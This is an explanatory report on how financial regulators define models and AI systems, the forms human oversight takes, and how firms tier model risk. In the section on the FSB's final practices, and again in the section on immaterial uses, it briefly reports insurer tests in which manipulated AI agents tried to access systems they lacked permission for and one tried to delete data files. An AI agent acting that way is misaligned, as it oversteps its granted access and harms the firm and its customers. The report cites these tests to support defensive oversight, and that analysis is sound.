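# Human oversight of financially material automated models: assigning the duty, proving it, and whether it should depend on the technique

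## Models, model risk and the forms of human oversight

In finance, a model is a quantitative method or system that turns input data into an estimate, a score or a decision. Banks use models to grant credit and to work out how much capital to hold against losses. Insurers use them to set premiums, and trading firms use them to place orders. Human oversight is the work people do to check these models, limit their use, correct their results and, if necessary, switch them off. Firms share this work with their supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks and insurers.

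### One loan application

Take an invented but ordinary case. A woman applies online for a $15,000 car loan. The lender's system takes her income, her debts and her time in her current job from the form, and fetches her repayment history from a credit bureau, a company that collects such records. The scoring model converts each item into a number, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. Analysts at the lender estimated those weights earlier, from the records of past borrowers who did or did not repay. In a common design, logistic regression, a formula then turns the sum, z, into a probability of default:

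p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For this applicant, z is −3.18, so p is 4%. The lender's policy is to approve anyone below 5%, and the system approves the loan within seconds without anyone at the lender looking at the application.

The lender also uses the 4% to calculate its expected loss, which it takes into account when setting the interest rate and its reserves. If it expects to lose 60% of the balance when a borrower defaults, its expected loss on this loan is $15,000 × 0.04 × 0.60, or $360. Other models may follow the loan for years. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes a large regional bank that uses machine learning to spot small businesses running short of cash. In 2022 the bank identified over 95% of the small-business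 loans that went bad, and did so at least three months before the borrowers had trouble paying. More than 80% of the borrowers it identified as at risk then avoided default. The case study gives no count of false alarms, though, so some of those businesses may never have been heading for default.

Firms build models like these with quite different techniques:

- Fixed rules: staff write the conditions by hand, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy.
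- Regression scorecards: analysts estimate one weight per variable from past loans, as in the example above, and can read each weight off the page.
- Machine learning: an algorithm finds the patterns in the data itself, often among hundreds of variables that interact; several banks decide card and car-loan applications this way.
- Generative AI: a system produces new text or other content, such as a draft credit proposal based on a company's accounts.
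- AI agents: a system plans and carries out a chain of tasks with little human involvement, such as looking for new kinds of fraud and proposing ways to block them.

Some legal and supervisory definitions of "model" do not cover everything on this list, and the 2026 US guidance leaves out part of it.

### Two sources of model risk

The Financial Stability Board defines model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on "incorrect or misused models". Incorrect models and misused models are separate failures that need separate remedies.

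The model may be incorrect because the analysts estimated its weights during a boom. If the true probability of default for applicants like this one is 8%, the expected loss on her loan is $720. Across 10,000 such loans, the lender faces $7.2 million of expected losses instead of the $3.6 million it planned for, and by its own policy it should have refused every one of them. Bad input data, a mistaken assumption or a change in how borrowers behave after the model goes live can do the same damage.

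People can misuse a model that has no errors. If the lender's scorecard is accurate for salaried people buying cars, a sales manager could still misuse it by running it on self-employed builders who want working capital. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, states that a fundamentally sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misapply it. Re-estimating the weights on more car loans would not make the scorecard more reliable for the builders. Overseers therefore also have to monitor how people use the model, so that they notice when the use changes and can test whether the model works for the new one.

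The Federal Reserve describes model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A faulty score that shuts an applicant out of credit harms the applicant but may barely affect the bank's accounts. *Humans keeping AI in check* (Prenio and Yong, 2021) compared policy documents from financial authorities in nine jurisdictions and found that, for AI, authorities viewed a model's reliability in terms of avoiding harm to consumers, such as discrimination. People who agree that a model is "high risk" may therefore mean different things, either risk to the bank or risk to consumers.

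### Reviewing a case and overseeing a model

"Human oversight" refers to two activities that catch different mistakes. In case-level review, a person examines a single output, such as the decision on one loan. In model-level oversight, people test the model before launch, approve it for certain uses, set limits on it and monitor its results. Much of the argument about whether a firm "has a human in the process" arises because people are referring to different activities.

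An underwriter, an employee who assesses loan applications, may discover from the woman's file that the credit bureau has mixed up her record with a stranger's, or that she started a better-paid job last week. But the underwriter can't tell from one file that the 4% figure should have been 8%, because the woman will most likely repay at either figure.

That mistake is visible only across many borrowers. Among 1,000 borrowers whom the model scored at 4%, about 40 should default, give or take about six by chance if defaults are independent. If 80 default, something is wrong. Real defaults bunch together in recessions, so analysts have to allow a wider margin. The Federal Reserve calls this comparison of predictions with results "outcomes analysis". It is one part of validation, the independent check that a model is sound and fit for its use. Validators also examine the model's design, including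 its assumptions and choice of data, usually before the bank first uses it. If the bank has an urgent business need to use a model sooner, it is supposed to compensate, for example by limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

Even a scorecard with excellent statistics will turn down an applicant who has a stranger's debts on her record, and only someone who looks at her case can correct the mistake.

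People can strongly influence a model's decisions without reviewing individual cases. In one example from the Financial Stability Board, a retail lender wants to replace an older model with a machine-learning one that performs somewhat better but is hard to explain. Before launch, the lender's consumer-compliance experts find that some seemingly harmless variables correlate with characteristics the lender is not allowed to use, and the lender removes those variables. Because it cannot fully judge whether the design is sound, the lender also sets a higher performance standard and plans to run the old model alongside the new one for comparison.

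Whether a check is case-level or model-level can depend on what counts as the "case". The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank with an AI agent that looks for emerging fraud patterns and proposes detection rules. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it takes effect. This is case-level review of the agent, since a person approves each of its outputs, but it is model-level oversight for a customer whose card payment is declined, because an approved rule can act on any number of payments that no analyst sees. The agent has helped develop or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and the bank processes millions of payments a day. A firm's claim that a human approves everything is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the human approves each rule or each decision about a customer.

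### Six forms of human oversight

The Financial Stability Board listed six common forms of oversight in June 2026 and noted that there may be others. The table gives each form with the example from the consultation report and an invented version for the car lender.

| Form | What people do | Financial Stability Board example | At the car lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision the system makes | Approval of a health insurance claim | An underwriter signs off each loan |
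| AI-in-the-loop | Stay in control while AI helps them monitor | Staff respond to automated alerts | Software flags an odd run of approvals and an analyst investigates |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically, or only where necessary | Staff take over from a chatbot when a customer grows frustrated | An underwriter takes only the applications close to the 5% cut-off |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the system has, set guardrails and manage its overall impact | Oversight of AI agents | Executives cap automatic approvals at $25,000 |
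| Kill switch | Halt the system or restrict what it does | Disabling algorithmic trading | The head of credit suspends automatic approvals |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and provide redress | A customer appeals a loan denial | A person reconsiders a refused application |

A firm can use several of these forms of oversight on one model, and most have an obvious drawback. Human-in-the-loop suits decisions where accuracy matters more than speed, so it is impractical for much of trading. AI-in-the-loop becomes useful when a firm has too many models for its staff to monitor unaided, but the monitoring software must itself be checked. Contestability relies on customers to appeal, which borrowers may do if the model wrongly refuses them but have no reason to do if it wrongly approves them, so the lender learns little from appeals about the loans it should not have made.

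A kill switch can be a gradual handover instead of a complete shutdown. The Financial Stability Board includes arrangements in which work passes in steps from the automated system back to people. These arrangements depend on people still being able to do the work. If the car lender has approved loans automatically for ten years, it may have few underwriters left to take over. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a trade-press article on the final version of the sound practices, reports that the Board also counts the loss of staff skills among the risks of AI.

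That final version appeared on 15 October 2026. DIGIT reports that it contains 12 voluntary practices, including human oversight in proportion to the risks, complexity and autonomy of each application. After the consultation, the Board added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. Tests at a large life insurance company give some support to the concern about agents. Testers were able to manipulate agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. An agent may take many steps to reach a single result, and a person who approves only the result could miss attempts like these. This is a good reason to pair highly autonomous systems with human-in-command, as the Board does, so that people fix the boundaries beforehand.

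Choosing a form from the list does not make the oversight work. The Financial Stability Board lists the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight as a common misconception about AI. Its test is whether the people involved have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. An underwriter with 40 seconds per file and a bonus for volume is in the loop but has little time or incentive to intervene.

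### Effective challenge and the three lines of defence

US regulators had settled on nearly the same test fifteen years earlier. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the guidance known as SR 11-7. It made model risk a supervisory subject in its own right, which examiners could raise with a bank as they would raise bad loans. The regulators traced the risk to the two sources above, error and misuse. Their central remedy was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. They thought this required competence, influence and the right incentives. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies replaced SR 11-7 but kept effective challenge. Under the new guidance, challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and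 enough standing in the organisation to bring about change.

Banks commonly organise this work into three lines of defence. The first line is the model's owners, who answer for it day to day. At the car lender, these are the analysts who build the scorecard and the lending managers who use it. The second line is independent risk and validation staff, who test the scorecard, challenge its assumptions and can object to its use. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. An auditor would check whether the validators tested the scorecard and whether anyone fixed the faults they found, but would not rebuild it.

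The Federal Reserve divides the roles similarly without using the phrase. It warns of conflicts of interest between the groups that develop models and those that validate them, and it confines internal audit to judging whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective. It also holds that good validation depends more on the rigour of the review than on organisational structure. This caution is useful because a validation team can report to the right executive and still approve every model without proper scrutiny.

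The underwriter who reviews individual loans normally belongs to the first line, alongside the people who want the loans made. Someone else therefore has to test this case-level control, just as someone else has to test the scorecard. The Financial Stability Board applies similar reasoning to monitoring, which it would assign to staff who did not help design the system.

### Binding law and supervisory guidance

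Some of these duties are law and some are advice. A firm that breaches a law or binding regulation can face penalties or, in some cases, claims from customers. Supervisory guidance sets out what a supervisor considers good practice. The Federal Reserve is unusually explicit that its 2026 guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not be criticised by supervisors for departing from it. Supervisors may still act against violations of law, or "unsafe or unsound practices", that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank could therefore skip the recommended validation of its scorecard without breaching any rule, but supervisors could act if the scorecard then led it to discriminate unlawfully or to lend so badly that it put its own safety in doubt.

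The Financial Stability Board has no power to bind firms. It offers its practices as options, and a firm that adopts all of them must still meet the law of the country where it operates.

Prenio and Yong found in their 2021 survey that most documents on AI in finance were discussion papers and statements of principle. The main exception was the European Union's proposal for a general AI law, which has since passed. They also found that existing rules on governance and validation already applied to AI models, but that authorities treated human involvement as more of a necessity for AI than for traditional models. They explain this partly by accountability, since a supervisor can hold a person responsible for a decision but cannot hold an algorithm responsible. That reason applies equally to a neural network, a regression scorecard and a page of fixed rules.

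## Deciding whether a tool is covered

Regulators treat neural networks, regression scorecards and fixed rules differently, so a firm has to find out which requirements apply to a tool before deciding who should review it. To do this, the firm lists every tool that influences a decision about money and checks each one against the definition that binds or guides the firm. Even ordinary tools are classified differently under different definitions. A spreadsheet that sets loan rates is a model under the Indian central bank's draft guidance, but usually not under the American guidance. US and UK bank supervisors count a logistic scorecard as a model, but it may not be an "AI system" under European Union law.

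### Making the list

Banks call the list a model inventory. The name is slightly misleading, because the list is more complete when staff start from decisions. At the car lender, staff would write down each point at which the firm approves a loan, sets a rate, adds to its reserves or pays a dealer, then trace where each number or yes-or-no answer came from. If they listed only what they already think of as models, they would miss the pricing spreadsheet a colleague built years ago and the approval rule in the loan software.

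Tracing back also identifies tools that the lender bought. The Federal Reserve applies the same principles to vendors' data, parameter values and complete models, while accepting that a vendor may keep its code and methods private. A lender that buys its scores from a credit bureau therefore still has a model to list.

Regulators differ on how much the inventory should contain. The Federal Reserve describes an inventory as common industry practice and leaves its contents fairly open, referring only to enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all of them together. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), which supervises the country's banks and many of its other lenders, asks for much more detail. Under its draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), published in June, each entry should name the model's owners, developers, validators and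 approvers. It should also give the risk tier, the intended use, the other models that feed it or depend on it, and the main findings from validation, monitoring and audit. A firm should not use a model that is missing from the inventory, and it should keep a retired model there for at least ten years. Staff may need the old entry to answer a complaint about a car loan, for example, because the loan can still be running after the model that priced it is retired.

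The record of dependencies is easy to skip, but without it a change to a model can have unintended effects. The car lender uses its 4% default estimate to decide on approval, set the interest rate and calculate reserves. An analyst who re-estimates the scorecard with only approvals in mind will also change the interest rate and the reserves.

### The American definition

SR 26-2, the guidance that the Federal Reserve and other agencies issued in April 2026 to replace SR 11-7, defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies "statistical, economic, or financial ..." and turns input data into "quantitative estimates". A tool must meet every part of this definition. A program that adds up an applicant's existing debts produces a number, but it is not a model because it estimates nothing and applies no theory.

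The agencies also name what they leave out:

- simple arithmetic, such as the calculations in many spreadsheets;
- deterministic rules and software, which always give the same output for the same input, if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies their design or use;
- generative AI and agentic AI.

The definition is narrower than the one in SR 11-7. The 2011 text did not include the word "complex" and also counted methods that applied mathematical theories. The agencies do not explain how complex a method has to be, so whether small models are covered is open to dispute.

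Most of the difficult cases depend on the condition about theory. Suppose the car lender prints its scorecard as a table of points, with some for three years in the same job and some for a clean repayment history. The calculation is simple, deterministic arithmetic that a clerk could do by hand. The scorecard is still a model, because analysts used statistics to estimate the weights.

A rule can fall inside or outside the definition for the same reason. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 45% of income. The rule is outside the definition if an executive chose 45% from experience, but arguably inside it if analysts chose that figure after studying which past borrowers defaulted, because statistical theory then underlies the design. Both versions refuse the same people, and nobody can tell from the code how the figure was chosen, so whoever compiles the inventory has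 to ask.

Banks must now rely more on this general test, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) withdrew several older documents on the same day. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), these included its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and the agencies' 2021 statement on models in anti-money-laundering systems. A bank must therefore use the general definition to decide whether its money-laundering alerts are models. A statistical score for unusual behaviour would normally count as a model, but an alert for every cash deposit above a fixed sum normally would not.

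Unlike the other two exclusions, the exclusion of generative and agentic AI depends entirely on technique. The agencies' stated reason is that these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies leave each bank to work out suitable controls through its own risk management. Other kinds of AI are still covered, so a machine-learning scorecard that produces a default probability is a model under SR 26-2, just as a regression scorecard is. The OCC also announced in April that the agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

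Coverage also depends partly on a bank's size. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets. It generally does not cover smaller banks, but may still be relevant to those that have many complex models or do business beyond traditional community banking. The OCC therefore tells community banks that the guidance applies to all of them, subject to those limits. In 2025, the OCC had already clarified that its earlier guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. SR 26-2 does not cover lenders that don't belong to a banking group, whatever their size.

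If SR 26-2 covers a tool, the agencies have only described good practice for it. Non-compliance brings no supervisory criticism, even for a large bank whose tool is clearly a model.

### The OCC's questions about generative and agentic AI

On 4 November the OCC, acting alone, addressed the systems that the April guidance had left out. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026) is a framework for the examiners who inspect national banks. The OCC takes the term from a recent executive order and uses it for the technologies that US law had called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term is therefore broader than the title suggests, and would include a chatbot that answers questions about card fees.

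The OCC notes that the April principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is therefore "more applicable" to the generative and agentic kinds. The framework has sixteen components, including permitted use, human control, testing, cybersecurity and internal audit. Examiners may use these to decide what to ask about, but they should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. For example, if a language model gives borrowers wrong information, the bank should handle it as a compliance problem.

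*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that some model risk principles may be instructive for these systems, with validation and monitoring adapted to how fast a system changes and how much its outputs vary. It also describes what a bank may record before deploying a system: its intended and excluded uses, who may use it, which data it can access, what actions it can take, and when a person has to review or suspend it. For an assistant that drafts credit assessments, this record might fit on one page.

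The OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), and the framework contains no enforceable standards. Morrison Foerster nonetheless tells clients that the document gives insight into what examiners may consider. Banks that know the likely questions will probably prepare answers, so the framework could influence their behaviour without formally requiring anything.

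Under the OCC's approach, a bank's classification of a system depends more on the system's consequences than on its sophistication. In one of the OCC's examples, a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. SR 26-2's definition would have excluded that agent.

### India's definition by use

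The RBI starts from what a tool does in the business. Its June draft describes a model as having three components: inputs (data and assumptions, including those based on judgement), processing (statistical, mathematical, economic, financial or other techniques, including AI), and outputs that the firm uses in its operations and decisions. The draft also covers algorithms, interfaces, "decision-based rules" and other computational tools whose use materially affects decisions. This applies whether or not the firm recognises the tool as a model, so a firm cannot exclude a tool by calling it a calculator.

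The RBI gives such a calculator as an example. A spreadsheet takes the borrower type, loan length, credit score and collateral value, looks up margins in a grid and returns a lending rate. The RBI accepts that a firm may regard this as a basic mathematical tool, but says the firm should treat it as a model once the firm uses the result to set rates or credit terms.

To use invented figures, the spreadsheet might start from a base rate of 7%, add 2.5 points for the score band and 0.5 for a long loan, and subtract 0.25 for good collateral, giving 9.75%. SR 26-2 would normally exclude it because it only adds and subtracts. But if someone enters 1.5 instead of 2.5 in the grid, and the lender has $200 million of loans in that score band, the lender would lose $2 million of interest a year.

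The broad definition creates extra work for firms. The draft requires independent validation of every model, and it applies not only to large banks but also to small co-operative banks, non-bank lenders of every size class and credit information companies. A small lender that runs its business on spreadsheets could have dozens of models. The RBI lets firms scale the work to each model's risk, which helps, but they still have to find, list and check every model.

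The RBI's draft also makes human oversight depend on technique, because it puts the oversight provisions in a later chapter on AI and machine learning and lets each firm define which of its models belong there. The pricing spreadsheet gets an inventory entry, a validator and an approver, but doesn't automatically get the human oversight that the chapter describes. A logistic scorecard might or might not get that oversight, depending on the firm's definition.

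The RBI's first draft, in August 2024, dealt only with models used in credit, according to its June 2026 consultation notice (RBI, 2026), and the scope has since widened. *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the RBI issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026. The article's account matches the June draft on the kinds of institution covered, independent validation even where a vendor supplies its own assurance, board-committee approval for high-risk models, and human oversight of AI. It does not give the final definition of a model. The RBI may have altered the June wording or dropped the spreadsheet illustration, so a firm in India should check the definition before relying on the answers below.

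### Britain and Canada

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, set out its approach in a 2023 supervisory statement, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It applies to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA's definition closely follows the American wording of 2011, including its reference to mathematical theories. The important difference is that the PRA allows the output to be qualitative, so a system that writes a paragraph on an applicant's prospects is not ruled out by the form of its output. Such a system would struggle to qualify under the American definition, even without the exclusion for generative AI, because a paragraph is not a quantitative estimate.

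The PRA also has a middle category, which the American agencies lack. It asks firms to consider applying the relevant parts of their model risk controls to deterministic methods, such as sets of decision rules, that are not models but are complex and matter to business decisions. The legal weight also differs. A supervisory statement is not a binding rule, but it sets out the PRA's expectations.

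Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, published its revised Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. Until then the 2017 version, which addresses deposit-taking institutions, remains in place. The new version adds insurers and expressly includes AI and machine learning. OSFI's definition of a model has the same three components as the Indian one (input, processing and result) and covers the application of judgemental assumptions as well as statistical techniques. There is a good case that the pricing spreadsheet is a model under that wording, since it contains only somebody's judgement about margins. Unlike the RBI, OSFI gives no example that settles the question.

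### The European Union's definition of an AI system

The EU's AI Act is binding law and regulates "AI systems" in every industry. A bank in the EU may therefore have a tool that its banking supervisor counts as a model but that is not an AI system under the Act, or the reverse. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may adapt after deployment, but it doesn't have to.

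Inference is the condition that separates AI from ordinary software. The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. This excludes the 45% rule if an executive chose the figure. A boosted-tree scorecard clearly meets the condition because no person writes its rules. An algorithm builds the scorecard by adding together many small decision trees, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left.

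Logistic regression falls between the two. Its weights also come from data, so on a plain reading it infers, but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 suggest that it is outside the definition. In a passage on mathematical optimisation, the Commission excludes systems that improve or speed up traditional optimisation methods, and it gives linear and logistic regression as examples of those methods. It excludes these systems because, although they can infer, they do not go beyond "basic data processing". It treats many years of established use as a sign that a system belongs in this group.

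Lenders can read the passage broadly or narrowly. On the broad reading, a scorecard built with logistic regression is not an AI system. On the narrow reading, the passage excludes only systems that help with some other calculation, such as a quick approximation of a slow simulation, so it does not exclude a scorecard that decides who gets a loan. The Commission's choice of example supports the broad reading, as does the long history of credit scorecards. But the Act lists the assessment of individuals' creditworthiness among its high-risk uses, and logistic regression is a standard technique for that job. It would be odd for the legislators to single out credit scoring and not cover one of its most common forms.

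The narrow reading seems somewhat better, but not by enough to rely on. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A lender that treats its scorecard as exempt takes the risk that the Court will reject the broad reading.

### Five tools against four definitions

The table applies the American, Indian, British and EU definitions to five tools, assuming that the rules apply to the firm and that each tool has a real influence on lending or payments. The spreadsheet contains margins that managers chose by judgement. The underwriting assistant is a language model that reads an application and drafts a recommendation. Staff wrote every rule the payment agent follows, and the agent can send money without human approval.

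| Tool | United States, SR 26-2 | India, June draft | Britain, SS1/23 | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet pricing calculator | No: simple arithmetic | Yes: the draft's own illustration | **Uncertain:** depends on whether the margins count as a financial technique or assumption | No: people wrote the rules |
| Logistic scorecard | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Uncertain:** depends on how one reads the Commission's guidelines |
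| Boosted-tree scorecard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language-model underwriting assistant | No: generative AI | Yes | **Uncertain, probably yes:** the output can be qualitative | Yes |
| Rules-based payment agent | No: rules without theory | Yes: decision rules with a material impact | **Uncertain, probably no:** but the firm should consider model controls if the rules are complex | **Uncertain, probably no:** people wrote the rules |

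Only the boosted-tree scorecard gets a clear yes everywhere. The American column is the most definite because its exclusions are based on technique, but a small change to a tool can reverse the answer. The "no" for the spreadsheet becomes doubtful if analysts estimate its margins from default data. If the payment agent starts using a statistical fraud score to decide which payments to send, at least the score is a model. The agent around it may still fall under the agentic exclusion, since the agencies do not define "agentic".

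Combined tools cause the most trouble in practice. Suppose the language-model assistant reads the scorecard's 4% and writes "low risk, recommend approval". Under SR 26-2 the scorecard is a model and the assistant is not. It is sensible to give each part its own entry and record the link between them. Otherwise the bank might validate the 4% carefully but never check whether the assistant describes it correctly, or it might conclude that the scorecard inside the assistant is out of scope because the assistant is.

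Tools judged not to be covered should stay on the list too, with the reason and the date, because people change how they use them. A salesman's spreadsheet for giving customers a rough quote is a basic tool under the Indian draft until the lender starts charging the rate it shows. The Federal Reserve also expects a bank's own risk management to choose suitable controls for tools outside its guidance, and a bank can't do that for a tool it has removed from the list.

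## Rating how much depends on the model

A firm's inventory may list hundreds of models, and the firm can't check them all with equal care, so it gives each one a risk tier that sets how strictly people test, approve and watch it. To choose the tier, staff judge how much depends on the model's output and how easily the model could go wrong or do damage, then combine those judgements. If they average the scores, the firm can end up watching a sophisticated marketing tool more closely than the plain formula that prices all its loans.

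### The parts of model risk in the American guidance

The Federal Reserve begins with inherent risk, which comes from how people built the model. It rises with the model's complexity, the number of assumptions and how much its results depend on them. Poor inputs and gaps in the data also add to it. The car lender's scorecard is simple, but its inherent risk could still be considerable if the analysts had data only from boom years.

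Exposure is the weight the model's output carries in the bank's business decisions. A bank can often measure it by portfolio size. A scorecard that governs $2 billion of loans has a hundred times the exposure of an identical one that governs $20 million. Because exposure depends on how the bank uses the model, the bank can't simply adopt the tier its vendor suggests.

Rating a model's purpose takes judgement. The Federal Reserve generally considers models riskier if they help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. By that standard, a model that calculates required capital is riskier than one that forecasts call-centre demand.

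A model's materiality depends on both its exposure and its purpose. Either can make it highly material, because the agencies want more rigorous oversight of models that are highly material "either through model exposure or purpose". If a bank scores a small regulatory model 1 for exposure and 5 for purpose, then averages the two to get 3, the result no longer shows the high purpose score that made the model important. Taking the higher of the two scores would be closer to the agencies' wording.

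The overall size of the risk is then the inherent risk considered in light of materiality. The agencies give no scale or formula for combining the two. They do say that a bank may handle a model it considers immaterial by identifying it, monitoring its performance, and watching for conditions that could make it material later.

### Immaterial uses that can still do damage

That light treatment is reasonable for a model that only produces a number for a minor decision, but much less safe for a system that can act. The Financial Stability Board separates materiality from risk for this reason. Its June consultation defines the materiality of an AI use as its importance to the firm's viability, its critical operations and its ability to meet key legal obligations, including those to customers. Risk is defined as the attributes that can harm the firm or its customers, such as autonomy, complexity,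 weak security and access to sensitive data.

The Board's example is an AI agent with a low-materiality task and wide access to the firm's systems or data. Suppose the car lender uses an agent to file meeting notes. If the agent stopped working, staff would file the notes themselves and no customer would notice. But if the agent can also edit the customer database, it could delete repayment records. In the insurer's tests described earlier, one agent did try to delete data files.

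The opposite combination is also common. A pricing formula with four inputs may be essential to a lender and have few ways to fail. A firm that records only one overall score for each tool can't distinguish that formula from the filing agent, even though they need different remedies. The lender should check the formula's figures carefully and remove the agent's access to the database.

Other authorities use overlapping lists of factors. The framework the OCC (2026) wrote for its examiners in November includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into tiers. According to Morrison Foerster, the factors a bank may consider under it include the consequence of a decision, whether anyone can reverse it, its impact on customers and on the bank's finances, and the system's autonomy, permissions and links to other systems. Reversibility is a useful addition because two errors of the same size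 can have very different results. A bank that sends $50,000 to a fraudster may never get it back, but a lender that quotes the wrong rate can correct it before the customer signs.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, consulted in November 2025 on guidelines for managing AI risk. It proposed that firms assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Firms in Singapore should check whether the proposal has changed before basing a scoring method on it.

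A single rating for a whole agent system may be too coarse. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story on the Financial Stability Board's final version, reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. To do this, a firm has to rate the agent's actions separately. For example, reading a customer's file and changing the customer's bank details would get different ratings, even though the same agent does both.

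#### Human review as a reason for a lower tier

Several of these methods allow human review to lower a system's rating. According to Morrison Foerster, classification under the OCC framework may depend on the potential consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system, and the degree of human oversight. Lowering the rating for human review makes sense up to a point, because a draft that an underwriter rewrites can do less harm than a decision that takes effect immediately.

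The rating can also become circular. A lender gives its underwriting assistant a low tier because an underwriter checks every draft. A year later, a manager sees the low tier and decides that underwriters need to check only one draft in ten. The rating is now too low because most of the review that justified it has stopped.

The Financial Stability Board offers a solution, in which firms assess both inherent risk, the risk before any controls, and residual risk, the risk that remains once controls are in place. (The Federal Reserve instead uses "inherent risk" for the risk that comes from a model's design.) The lender should set the amount of human review from the rating before controls, then use the residual rating to judge whether that review is enough.

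### Why averaging the scores fails

The RBI addresses the problem of combining factors most directly. Under its June draft, a model's tier should reflect materiality, complexity and other relevant factors. Materiality covers the model's significance to the business, its financial and operational impact, and its potential implications for consumers. Complexity covers how hard the model is to understand and oversee, including any difficulty in explaining its results. For AI models, firms should also consider how much they rely on the output and how much autonomy they allow.

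The draft then adds that no factor should offset or dilute another. For example, the RBI says that a highly material model's low complexity should not disproportionately reduce its tier.

An invented example shows how easily this happens. A lender scores each model from 1 to 5 for materiality (M), complexity (C) and autonomy (A), and takes the average:

score = (M + C + A) / 3

The lender's pricing formula sets the interest rate on $2 billion of loans. The formula has only a few terms, and a loan officer enters the inputs and reads out the rate, so it scores 5, 1 and 1. The lender also uses a machine-learning tool to choose which existing customers receive a promotional email. The tool scores 2, 5 and 2.

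| Model | Materiality | Complexity | Autonomy | Average | Score with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing formula | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.33 | 4.0 |
| Machine-learning marketing tool | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The average ranks the marketing tool higher, even though the lender could lose more money from the formula. If the formula is wrong by half a percentage point, the lender loses $10 million of interest a year, whereas a useless marketing tool wastes its $1 million email budget. The marketing tool would have to be ten times as likely to fail for the two expected losses to be equal.

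Averaging complexity and materiality goes wrong because it lets a point of complexity make up for a missing point of materiality. Complexity makes failure more likely and harder to notice, but it does not increase the amount of money that depends on the output.

A floor corrects this. The lender keeps the average but never lets the score fall more than one point below materiality:

score = max[(M + C + A) / 3, M − 1]

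The pricing formula rises to 4 and the marketing tool stays at 3, which reverses their order. If the lender's top tier starts at 4, the formula is now in it. The RBI does not prescribe this calculation. The "minus one" is a choice that lets simplicity lower a rating, but only by one step.

Multiplying the scores, a common alternative, makes the problem worse because the formula gets 5 × 1 × 1 = 5 and the marketing tool gets 2 × 5 × 2 = 20. Giving materiality half the total weight works better, putting the formula at 3.0 and the tool at 2.75. But if the lender lets the tool send more emails without approval and its autonomy score rises from 2 to 4, the tool reaches 3.25 and overtakes the formula again. With the floor, the more autonomous tool would average 3.67 and remain below the formula's 4.

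The floor has a drawback too. A model that scores 5, 3 and 3 also ends up at 4, so the final rating no longer distinguishes it from the far simpler pricing formula. This does little harm if both belong in the same tier anyway, and validators deciding which to examine first can go back to the separate scores.

It makes more sense to set floors only for the scores that measure possible harm, and to let complexity affect the rating only through the average. Applied strictly, the RBI's condition that no factor may dilute another would require a floor for complexity too. The marketing tool's complexity score of 5 would then raise its overall rating to 4, the same as the pricing formula's, which seems wrong for a tool that chooses who gets an email.

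The filing agent needs such a floor. It might score 1 for materiality, 3 for complexity and 4 for autonomy, an average of 2.67, which the materiality floor doesn't raise because it is zero. If the lender also scores the worst damage the agent could do with its current access, and that score is 5, a floor of 4 puts the agent in the top tier. The rating can come down once the lender removes that access.

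### Jersey's ladder

A firm can also rate its tools by matching them to written descriptions instead of calculating a score. The Jersey Financial Services Commission's *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector* (July 2026) contains a "materiality ladder" with three levels. The guidance creates no new requirements. Each level has eight factors, and the table shows four of them in shortened form.

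| Level | Impact on customers | Autonomy | Complexity | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None, or only indirect | None | Low | Easy to correct or stop |
| Medium | Indirect but real, or direct with meaningful human review | Supports decisions | Moderate | Possible with effort |
| Higher (material) | Direct, significant or hard to put right | High, with little human intervention at the time | High, opaque or adaptive | Hard to undo quickly |

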